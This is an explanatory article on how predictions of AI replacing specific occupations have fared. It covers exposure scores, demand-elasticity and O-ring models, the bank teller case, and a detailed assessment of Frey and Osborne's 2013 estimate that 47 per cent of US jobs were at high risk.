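# Can AI replace specific jobs? How predictions by occupation and by seniority have fared

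## How a job differs from its tasks, and how to score a prediction

Since the early 2010s, researchers and company leaders have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would take over particular jobs. A much-cited 2013 forecast put 47 per cent of US employment in occupations at high risk from computers. Later predictions covered radiologists, drivers, translators, call-centre staff, programmers, junior office workers and even chief executives. Such predictions usually combine a technical claim, that a machine will be able to do the work, with a claim about employment, that fewer people or nobody will hold the job. Either claim can come true without the other, mostly for ordinary economic reasons that predate AI.

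### The terms, and one bookkeeper

In a normal week, a bookkeeper at a small building firm enters invoices, matches the bank statement against the ledger, prepares the payroll, chases customers who have not paid, works out why a supplier charged twice, and asks the owner what a $400 card payment was for. Each of these is a *task*, a distinct piece of work within a job. Her *occupation* is the category used in official statistics for her and everyone else who does a similar set of tasks. The US government counts "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" as one occupation, and its O*NET database lists each occupation's tasks and skills.

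An occupation's *exposure* score measures how far AI could do its tasks, or is already used for them. A widely used version comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They count a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would cut the time it takes by at least half. They estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent at least half. The definition does not refer to job loss, which readers tend to miss. Alex Imas and a co-author complain in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when people are told a job is "80% exposed", they picture four-fifths of it disappearing.

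The scores are also less precise than they appear. In an analysis, Brookings, a Washington research institute, found that many occupations rank differently on exposure (what AI could do) than on usage (what people already do with it), and that different measures of exposure do not fully agree. Several clerical and office occupations similar to bookkeeping rank high on potential exposure and low on current use.

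*Automation* means that AI does a task that a person did before, as when software matches the bank statement to the ledger for a bookkeeper. *Complementarity* means that AI raises the value or output of a person's work instead of taking its place. If the bookkeeper uses the hours she saves to chase late payers, and the firm gets its money sooner, her time has become worth more to the firm. The same software can automate some of her work and complement the rest. *Displacement* is a fall, caused by automation, in the number of people who work in an occupation, as when a firm that had three bookkeepers needs only two. *Replacement* is the extreme case, in which AI does everything an employer needs from the job and nobody works in it any more. An occupation can lose many workers to displacement without being close to replacement.

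### How demand decides the number of jobs

Suppose a bookkeeping practice spends ten hours on each client's monthly accounts. If AI takes over a share s of those hours at no cost, the staff spend 10 × (1 − s) hours on each set. If wages are the practice's only cost and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to (1 − s) times its old level.

How many more accounts clients then buy depends on *demand elasticity*, written ε: the percentage by which purchases of a service rise when its price falls by one per cent. With a constant elasticity, purchases grow to (1 − s)^(−ε) times their old level. Employment is the hours per set of accounts multiplied by the number of sets, so relative to its old level it becomes

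(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−ε) = (1 − s)^(1 − ε).

When s is 0.5, the price halves and each account needs half the labour. If ε is 0.5, clients buy 41 per cent more accounts and employment falls to 0.71 times its original level. If ε is 1, they buy twice as many and employment does not change. If ε is 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as many and employment rises to 1.41 times its original level.

| Share of hours automated | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
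|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 |

So the same technical advance can shrink or enlarge an occupation, depending on demand, and a bigger advance makes the effect larger without changing its direction. Imas and his co-author describe the extreme case, in which customers buy the same amount whatever the price. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If buyers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs.

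Few real jobs meet the assumptions behind the table. AI costs money, and wages are rarely the only cost. If wages make up half of the price, automating half the hours cuts the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 23 per cent, where the simple formula gave a 41 per cent gain. The elasticity would have to reach about 2.4 just to keep employment level. A firm with little competition may keep the saving as profit, and then the price stays the same and hours fall by the full share s. The formula also assumes that pay, quality and the length of the working week stay fixed, and that elasticity is the same at every price. The last assumption is doubtful for large price changes, since a building firm, for example, needs only one set of accounts a month however cheap they become.

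The formula fails once no human task remains. With an elasticity of 1.5, it gives a tenfold rise in employment when AI does 99 per cent of the hours. The figure grows without limit as the share approaches 100 per cent, because each unit still needs some human time and the number of units grows faster than the time per unit shrinks. At 100 per cent, no human time is needed and employment is zero at any elasticity. Workers may well start to lose out before then. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a theoretical paper on the whole economy, total wages rise at first as automation spreads, then reach a ceiling and decline while people still do some of the tasks. In one illustration, with equal supplies of labour and capital, wages peak before half the tasks are automated.

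### Bottlenecks

A task is a *bottleneck task* if the job's output is worthless or illegal without it, and either AI cannot do it or the law or an employer reserves it for a person. The $400 card payment is a small example. Software can flag it, but somebody has to ask the owner what it was for, because only the owner knows. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson mention a similar case in *Expertise* (2025), where professionals file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense.

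If AI takes a share s of the hours and a person must still do the rest, output per worker can multiply by at most 1/(1 − s), even if the AI works instantly. That limit is twofold when AI takes half the hours and tenfold when it takes nine-tenths. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 per cent. Joshua Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) examines when this would hold. Lawyers relieved of document review might spend the time on strategy and client meetings, but if clients didn't want that much more legal work, firms would need fewer lawyers. By the formula above, with the price falling by 90 per cent, everyone keeps a job only if the elasticity of demand is at least 1.

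Reliability sets another limit. If a piece of work has ten steps and AI succeeds at each 95 per cent of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). To get all ten right 95 per cent of the time, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.5 per cent of the time. Somebody therefore has to spend hours checking the work.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a theory of automation around this problem. In their model, a person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let AI pass its output unchecked to the next AI step. They use "chain" for a run of AI steps with one human check at the end. The check costs the firm about the same however long the chain is, so the firm gains by adding steps until the falling chance of a correct result outweighs the saving. It may even gain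 by giving AI a step that a person does better, because that keeps the chain unbroken.

The order of tasks therefore matters. If a bookkeeper's software can read invoices, post them and match them to the bank statement in one go, she only has to check the matched ledger. If she has to phone a supplier partway through, she has to stop and check the software's work twice. Two occupations with the same share of exposed tasks can therefore end up with very different amounts of automation. In data on which tasks AI already carries out, Demirer and colleagues found that these tasks are next to one another more often than they would be by chance. They also found that, among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI carries out a smaller share of those whose exposed steps are scattered. One weakness is that O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it for that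 part of the study. But the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

Their model implies that better AI may change very little in a workplace for some time, then make a much longer chain worthwhile and change a lot at once, which makes trends hard to interpret.

### The O-ring model

The arithmetic so far counts units of output but ignores their quality. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) includes quality. It starts from a theory, published by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, that when production has many essential parts, one bad part ruins the whole. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

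In the version that Imas and his co-author write out, a job has n tasks, and the value of its output is the quality of each task multiplied together. A worker has h hours and splits them equally, and the quality of a task is the time spent on it multiplied by a constant a for the worker's skill. Output is then (ah/n)^n. Now a firm automates k of the tasks, and the machine does each of them at quality θ. The worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k tasks that are left, and output becomes

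θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

Suppose the bookkeeper divides her time equally among five tasks, and her output is the product of how well each is done. If software takes over one task and does it exactly as well as she did, she has a quarter more time for each of the other four. Each improves by a quarter, so output rises to 1.25^4 = 2.44 times its starting level. Output would fall below that starting level only if the software did its task less than about 41 per cent as well as she had. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, in which automating part of a job makes the worker more valuable because she attends to fewer things.

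In the same example, output rises and then falls as the firm automates more tasks. If software does three of the five tasks as well as the bookkeeper used to, output reaches 6.25 times its original level. With four tasks automated it is 5 times the original level, and with all five it returns to that level, because she has no tasks left to concentrate on. A firm with such software would have good reason to keep her on two tasks, unless her wages exceeded the value of the extra output.

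These figures should not be read as estimates, because they assume that quality rises in strict proportion to time. A bookkeeper who spends twice as long on the payroll does not make it twice as good. If extra time improves quality by less, the gains shrink, perhaps to very little. The objection to reading exposure scores as forecasts still holds. Gans and Goldfarb argue that an index that adds up a job's exposed tasks one by one will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another. They also show that firms may adopt automation in bundles, because automating one task changes the value of automating the next.

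Imas and his co-author point out that an employer gains more from automating a job's last human task than from automating an earlier one. If automating a task costs $10 million and nineteen other human tasks remain, the firm spends the money and still pays the worker. If it is the last human task, the firm saves the entire wage. The incentive to automate the remaining tasks therefore jumps when only a few are left, and jobs built around one or two core tasks are at greater risk than their exposure scores suggest. An occupation's pay could also rise for years before the occupation quickly disappears, so rising pay is weak evidence that an occupation is safe.

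### Which tasks go

A bookkeeper's tasks vary in difficulty, though that model treats them as equally hard, and Autor and Thompson argue that this variation determines what happens to pay and employment. Their model assumes that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, and that people with more expertise can do both easy and hard tasks, while people with less can do only the easier ones. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining ones are harder on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

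They illustrate this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that computers transformed in similar ways. Accounting clerks lost routine recording and reconciling but kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
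|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell by almost a third, and their pay rose by 39 per cent. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13 per cent.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained, and rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. These ratings predict which occupations pay more. Losing inexpert tasks went with higher pay and lower employment, while losing expert tasks went with lower pay and higher employment. Separately, employment grew in occupations where the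 total number of tasks rose and shrank where it fell. The theory also explains why employment in routine-heavy occupations fell for decades while pay in them often rose.

A simpler explanation of the bookkeeper's case is that software made clerks more productive, firms did not want much more bookkeeping, and employment fell, which is the result the demand formula gives for an elasticity below 1. Autor and Thompson concede that this is plausible, but their model rules it out by assuming an elasticity above 1. The rise in pay is some evidence for their explanation, since a fall in demand alone would tend to push pay down. Probably both things happened. Either way, pay and employment can move in opposite directions, so a forecaster who said only that an occupation would "suffer" made a prediction too vague to score.

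### Cash machines and bank tellers

Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs have long cited bank tellers. US banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and installed them faster from the mid-1990s. The machines took over some of the teller's most common tasks, such as paying out cash and taking deposits, but James Bessen found in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that teller jobs did not decline as the machines spread. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

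Multiplying the two changes gives 13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93. On these figures alone, new branches made up for most of the cut in tellers per branch. That would fit a demand elasticity of roughly 0.8 if a branch is the unit of output, if its cost fell in proportion to its teller hours, and if banks opened every new branch because of the machines. None of these assumptions is likely to be strictly true. The tellers' work also changed as one would expect from the O-ring model. Handling cash became less important, while dealing with small businesses and selling them financial products became more important.

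Bank teller jobs grew for decades despite ATMs, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* still presented tellers as a job that had survived, with 472,000 employed in 2018. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page gives 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent and the fall in job postings at almost two-thirds. That implies a starting point well below 600,000, so the counts evidently come from different series, but they agree that teller jobs have declined.

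The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in branches to online banking, such as depositing a cheque by phone, and expects video kiosks and more capable machines to reduce the number of tellers in the remaining branches. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but phone banking gave customers less reason to visit them, and savings on tellers' hours could not make up for that. Bessen was right about the period he studied, but anyone who concluded that automation generally leaves tellers, or workers like them, unharmed was proved wrong within about a decade.

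### Why losses may show up before new jobs

Timing can also make AI's effect on jobs look worse than it is. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, November 2026) distinguishes changes in existing work from the creation of new products and firms. A company that already has customers and a billing department can use AI to cut the hours it needs as soon as the software works. Someone who uses the same AI to start a business has to build a product and find buyers first, and may work alone for a year or two before hiring anyone. Payroll statistics therefore show the lost bookkeeping job well before they show the new firm's first employee.

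Esposito and Zhang's historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. From 1982 to 1998, newly founded US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost jobs overall. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later held 42 per cent of payroll jobs. New firms appear in every period, so these figures do not show that computers caused the growth, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge. Their comparison across industries comes closer to showing this. In the industries most exposed to automation, established firms were already falling behind by 1982. The later growth at new firms is much less certain, because the margin of error is larger than the estimate.

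They then simulate the effect of AI. If computing efficiency rises by 50 per cent overnight, and starting a new project also becomes easier, paid hours across the economy immediately fall by 4.6 per cent and take about three years to recover. If the same gain in efficiency spreads over seven years, which is closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours fall by only about 0.2 per cent and recover after about seven years. If new work enters the statistics one to three years late on average, a true dip of 0.23 per cent appears as 0.6 to 1.0 per cent.

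Payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026 show no clear difference between industries more and less exposed to language models, either in jobs lost at existing workplaces or in jobs gained at new ones. This fits the slow simulation, but Esposito and Zhang note that it is equally consistent with AI having had no effect on payrolls. Other studies they cite find 10 to 20 per cent more new firms in industries where AI can help with the tasks of founding one, but new firms do not necessarily have employees yet.

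All of this matters more for forecasts about the whole economy than for forecasts about one occupation. If bookkeeping jobs disappear and new companies create other jobs five years later, total employment may recover, but the prediction that bookkeepers would lose work will still have been correct.

### Scoring a prediction

To be scored, a prediction needs a subject, a size and a date, as in "The number of bookkeepers in the United States will fall by a fifth by 2030." "AI will transform accounting" is missing all three. Many well-known forecasts are only partly specific, with a vague deadline or a phrase such as "at risk" instead of a number. The fair approach is to score what the forecaster committed to and mark the rest as unscorable. A forecast whose deadline has not arrived remains undecided, however events seem to be going.

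The technical claim and the employment claim then get separate marks. The technical claim is right if AI can do what the forecaster named, and a claim about one task needs less evidence than a claim about a whole job. Software that matches bank statements as accurately as a bookkeeper settles a prediction about that task, but not one about the bookkeeper's whole job, which also includes phoning suppliers. A program may read scans as well as a radiologist does while hospitals go on hiring radiologists. A forecaster who predicted both the program and the end of the hiring gets the technical claim right and the employment claim wrong.

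The employment claim can be checked against the number of people in the occupation, new hiring, and pay. These can diverge, as they did for bookkeepers, so the claim has to be scored on the measure the forecaster chose. Gans points out that firms redraw jobs after automation, splitting a role or merging it with another, so a fall in one official category may partly be a change of title.

The US government's forecast for bank tellers can be scored because it gives an occupation, a size and a date. Metro's *Why bank tellers won't become extinct any time soon* reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of tellers to fall by nearly 8 per cent between 2014 and 2024, from 520,000 to 480,000. By 2025, one year past the deadline, the number was 339,200, or 35 per cent below the 2014 level. The forecast had the right direction, but the fall was more than four times as large as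 predicted.

Scoring a prediction also requires a comparison, because jobs come and go for many reasons. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of US workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Without the second figure, the first would look like damage from AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic; either could reduce hiring in exposed occupations even if AI had no effect. Companies' own explanations do not settle the cause, because, as Brookings warns, a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit to having over-hired.

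Researchers often express the comparison as a *relative employment gap*, which is how far employment in one group falls short of where it would be if it had kept pace with a comparison group. Suppose the number of young bookkeepers falls to 90 per cent of its starting level while the number of young workers in less exposed occupations grows to 110 per cent. The gap is 1 − 90/110, or 18 per cent, although the number of young bookkeepers fell by only 10 per cent. If some people who would have become bookkeepers took jobs in the comparison group instead, they count both as a loss in bookkeeping and as growth in the comparison group, so the gap overstates AI's effect.

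## The 2013 forecast that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk

The best-known number in this debate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by any computer-controlled equipment, including robots. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) counted more than 4,100 citations of the paper within six years, and listed studies that had applied its occupation scores to Australia, Germany, Japan, South Africa and many other countries. The number measures something narrower than most people who quote it suppose, so readers need to know exactly what it measures before they can judge its accuracy.

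### From 70 hand labels to 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations, the ones that they and a group of machine-learning researchers felt surest about. Together they read each occupation's O*NET description and task list and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers, accountants and technical writers. Doctors, clergy, plumbers, waiters and chief executives were among those that got a 0.

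To extend these judgements to the rest of the labour market, Frey and Osborne settled on three engineering obstacles that make some jobs hard to automate, and picked nine O*NET variables to represent them.

| Obstacle | What machines found hard in 2013 | O*NET variables |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
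| Creative intelligence | Producing ideas that are valuable as well as new | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Reading people's emotions and responding sensibly | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

For most of these, O*NET rates the level a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges into crates quickly is a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery is a high level.

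Each occupation thus becomes a list of nine numbers, x. A statistical model called a classifier gives the list a hidden score f(x), which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. In ordinary logistic regression, the score f is a weighted sum of the nine variables. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, which assumes only that occupations with similar values on those variables should have similar scores. The 70 labels raise or lower the scores of similar occupations, and the probability for an occupation unlike any of the 70 stays close to 0.5. The variables can also interact. For example, originality might matter only in jobs that need little dexterity.

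They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier ranks the first higher about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for logistic regression. That is a good result, but it shows only that the group's labels fit the nine variables, and if the group mislabelled an occupation such as accountant, the classifier learned the mistake.

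Frey and Osborne then ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had data, covering 138 million jobs. They included the 70 they had labelled themselves because they regarded those labels as fallible, and its results sometimes contradicted them. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists waiters, labelled 0, with a probability of 0.94, and surveyors, labelled 1, with 0.38.

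Finally, Frey and Osborne sorted occupations into three groups by their estimated probability of automation. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and held 47 per cent of employment. Those between 0.3 and 0.7 held 19 per cent, and those below 0.3 held 33 per cent. The 47 per cent therefore includes every worker in an occupation just above 0.7 and none in an occupation just below it. For example, it excludes bus drivers and delivery drivers, because the classifier gave them 0.67 and 0.69, although Frey and Osborne's group had labelled both occupations as automatable.

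The method gives no reason to set the high-risk threshold at 0.7 rather than another value. Using employment data that exclude the self-employed, Coelli and Borland found that 64 per cent of workers are at high risk if the threshold is 0.5, 48 per cent if it is 0.7, and 31 per cent if it is 0.9.

### What they claimed about timing, and what others added

Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could potentially take over the high-risk occupations "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually go, so the 47 per cent cannot be scored as an employment forecast. It is an estimate of what would be technically possible, and it ignores future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. It also covers only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010 and only the substitution of machines for people, so it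 leaves out the extra demand that had kept bank tellers employed for decades.

Frey and Osborne were not entirely consistent about this. In the same paper they suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", and expected computers to replace people in the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon". They described a first wave that would replace most transport and logistics workers and most office support staff, then a plateau before the second wave while engineers worked on the remaining obstacles. A reader could reasonably have come away expecting heavy job losses by the early 2030s. Coelli and Borland doubt the two waves, because a logistic model trained on a near-even split of ones and zeros tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1, which leaves a gap in the middle whatever happens to jobs.

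Later accounts of the forecast dropped its hedges. *Oops*, a 2022 post from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes it as a claim that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of US jobs over 20 years. The post attacks the forecast, so the exaggeration helped its case. Even Michael Handel, who examined the evidence carefully for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, treats the figure as implying a 47 per cent fall in the number of jobs.

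The two authors objected to this. "Our study wasn't even a prediction", they wrote in a follow-up quoted by the American Action Forum. They said it estimated how exposed existing jobs were and had nothing to do with the pace of automation. They are right that they never forecast job losses, but their claim about pace is harder to reconcile with the study's "rough timeline".

Other researchers soon produced very different totals. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, working for the OECD, estimated that 9 per cent of US jobs were at risk. They used a survey in which individual workers report their own tasks, reasoning that people with the same job title do different things. The accounting firm PwC combined the same survey with Frey and Osborne's scores and got 38 per cent. Coelli and Borland advise against treating the 9 per cent as a correction of the 47. They think it is lower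 mostly because the survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which averages away differences between occupations.

### Doubts about the labels

The whole forecast depends on 70 yes-or-no judgements, and Coelli and Borland find several of them hard to defend. The group that made them labelled accountants and auditors automatable, although the O*NET tasks for those jobs include interviewing staff, advising managers and designing record-keeping systems. The group also assumed that enough data would be available for each job, but collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations it labelled automatable, 12 have average or higher ratings for "getting information".

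If an obstacle holds automation back, jobs that involve more of it should have lower predicted probabilities of automation. This is true of the creative and social variables, but jobs that involve more finger dexterity, manual dexterity or work in cramped spaces tend to have higher probabilities. Among the 70 hand-labelled occupations, these three variables have no clear relation to the labels. Frey and Osborne noticed that manual jobs were scoring high, and explained it by expecting robots to improve gradually. But they had also written that the problems of perception and manipulation would probably not be solved within a decade or two. If that was right, their probabilities for manual work were too high.

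### Checks against employment up to 2021

Most people have used the scores to predict which occupations would do badly. Employment figures can test those predictions, but they cannot settle whether machines are able to do a job.

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with employment growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving large occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities instead of the 0.7 cut-off, with growth 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 1 than at a probability of 0. The scores still accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in employment growth between occupations.

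Then they added a much older way of sorting jobs, by whether the work is routine or non-routine and whether it is manual or mental. The link with Frey and Osborne's scores shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Routine office and sales occupations had grown about nine points less than professional and managerial ones with the same score. Economists had been sorting jobs this way since 2003, so the new method had added very little to what they could already forecast. Some of its misses were large. The classifier put personal care aides at high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

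Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had cited as examples of vulnerable jobs, including fast-food workers, cashiers, lorry drivers, warehouse labourers and financial advisers. Between 2008 and 2018 their combined employment grew by 7.5 per cent, slightly more than the 6.6 per cent for all jobs. He then separated the occupations that earlier computing, such as office software and websites, had already changed from those for which robots and AI were the main new threat. Employment grew by 2.7 per cent in the first group and 13.9 per cent in the second.

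Telemarketing, the standard example of a doomed occupation, did lose 51 per cent of its jobs over that decade. But researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics attribute most of the fall to do-not-call registers and caller ID, which let people avoid calls from humans and machines alike. The forecast, which scored telemarketers at 0.99, was right that the occupation would decline, but automation was quite possibly not the main cause.

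Handel also calculated how unusual the job losses in the popular version of the forecast would be. For an occupation to shrink by nearly half in 20 years, it has to lose about a quarter of its jobs each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank that fast accounted for only 9 per cent of all jobs at the start. However, the decade he studied began before most of the technology in question existed. His list also comes from several authors, so he tested general claims about automation more than Frey and Osborne's scores.

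ITIF extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses. The scores therefore account for about 7 per cent of the variation in job losses (0.26 squared). ITIF's most quoted examples are insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk ranking, whose numbers rose by 16.4 per cent, and recreational therapists, at the bottom, whose numbers fell by 8.9 per cent. Two occupations out of 700 prove little, and the correlation is better evidence. It roughly agrees with Coelli and Borland's result, which works out at about 0.15. In both cases, higher risk scores were weakly associated with greater job losses.

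In the popular version of the forecast, 47 per cent of US jobs disappear by about 2033. That date has not arrived, but by ITIF's count the US economy added 16 million jobs in the first nine years after the forecast.

### The Chicago Fed's comparison, 2019 to 2024

Those checks all end before ordinary employers could buy a capable language model. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares the 2013 scores with official employment and pay data from 2019 to 2024. It also uses a newer measure by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, who analysed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to see which work activities people used it for, how well it did them and how much of each activity it covered. Tomlinson's group published the 40 occupations with the highest "AI applicability" and the 40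 with the lowest. Broady and her co-authors could match 70 of those 80 to a Frey and Osborne probability.

| 2013 risk group | Occupations | Of which shrank | Average change in employment | Median change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or above) | 36 | 21 | −3% | −3.5% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | 11 | −6% | −7.5% | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +0.5% | +22% |

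Only the low-risk group grew on average, which seems to partly support the forecast, but the medians calculated from the paper's occupation-by-occupation results support it less. The typical low-risk occupation barely grew, and half of the low-risk occupations shrank, compared with 58 per cent of the high-risk ones. A few large gains raise the low-risk average, notably those of prosthodontists (dentists who fit crowns and dentures) at 55 per cent and supervisors of firefighters at 35 per cent.

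Results varied much more within each group than between groups. In the high-risk group, telemarketers lost 51 per cent of their jobs, switchboard operators 47 per cent and roofers' helpers 42 per cent, while forklift and industrial truck operators gained 28 per cent. The largest gain of all, 131 per cent, was among fashion and other models, an occupation the classifier had given a probability of 0.98. Without models, the high-risk group's average change in employment falls from −3 to about −6 per cent, the same as the moderate group's, and its average pay rise falls from 26 to about 23 per cent. The two oddest results in the table, that the moderate-risk group did worse than the high-risk group and that pay rose fastest where the risk was greatest, are therefore due in large part to one unusual occupation.

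That can happen because the averages are unweighted. The occupation of model counts as much as that of customer service representative, which employed about three million people in 2019. How the 70 occupations were chosen matters even more. They were included because Copilot was either very useful or nearly useless for their work. This leaves out the middle of the range and about 90 per cent of the occupations Frey and Osborne scored, so the averages cannot represent the whole forecast.

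The pandemic also makes the employment figures hard to interpret. Broady and colleagues added up employment in the occupations at each end of the Copilot ranking. In the group with the least applicability, mostly manual and in-person work, employment fell by 9.5 per cent in 2020 and in 2024 was still 1.3 per cent below its 2019 level. In the group with the most, which includes writers, programmers and sales staff, it rose by 4 per cent over the five years, from nearly 8.3 million to 8.6 million. Lockdowns hit people who work with their hands or face to face much harder than people who could work from home, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, so this difference is weak evidence against the idea that AI is destroying jobs. In 2024, the last year of the data, employment fell slightly in the high-applicability group while it was still growing in the other. That year bears most directly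 on generative AI, but a single year is not enough to establish a trend.

Broady and her co-authors conclude that such scores indicate how jobs are being restructured and should not be read as forecasts of decline. Their data support the point about decline, but the restructuring is a reasonable guess, because they have no information on what people in these occupations did at work in 2019 or 2024.

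### Newer scores point at different jobs

Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to remain beyond machines for decades. They noted that chat programs had so far failed to convince judges that they were human. Broady and colleagues review what has happened since. In a 2024 study, people rated jokes from ChatGPT 3.5 as equally funny as human ones or funnier. In a 2025 study, several language models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, where people averaged 56 per cent. These results don't show that AI can write a screenplay or negotiate, but machines gained creative and social abilities much sooner than Frey and Osborne expected. Robots have also improved, but it is much less clear how well they can handle unfamiliar objects in untidy places.

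Researchers who built exposure scores after 2013 therefore ranked different jobs highest. Edward Felten and colleagues asked members of the public how closely ten AI applications relate to the abilities each occupation needs. Eloundou's group had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in O*NET. Tomlinson's group used the Copilot conversations and found the highest scores in writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service.

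Gao and Huang (2026) measured the size of the change in *The atomic structure of work*. They used language models to break 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 small steps, grouped steps with similar descriptions, and averaged each group's exposure under four sets of scores. The last column below is their own index.

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Eloundou, 2023 | Gao and Huang, 2026 |
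|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Monitoring equipment | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Planning and design | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Analysing data | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each can be compared, and that order has reversed. Across 618 occupations, those involving more language work tended to have a lower probability of automation in the 2013 forecast (a correlation of −0.40). Gao and Huang point out that anyone who followed the old ranking and retrained for analytical work moved towards the jobs now ranked as most exposed.

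The reversal is partly due to different definitions. Frey and Osborne counted robots and self-driving vehicles as automation. The later scores mostly concern language models, and some of them rate physical tasks as unexposed by definition, so a low score for roofers today does not show that the high score in 2013 was wrong. Felten's scores are some evidence that more than definitions changed, because they involved no language model and already ranked occupations in the newer order. Across all occupations, the 2013 scores and the 2026 index are almost uncorrelated (−0.08), so the ranking as a whole did not reverse.

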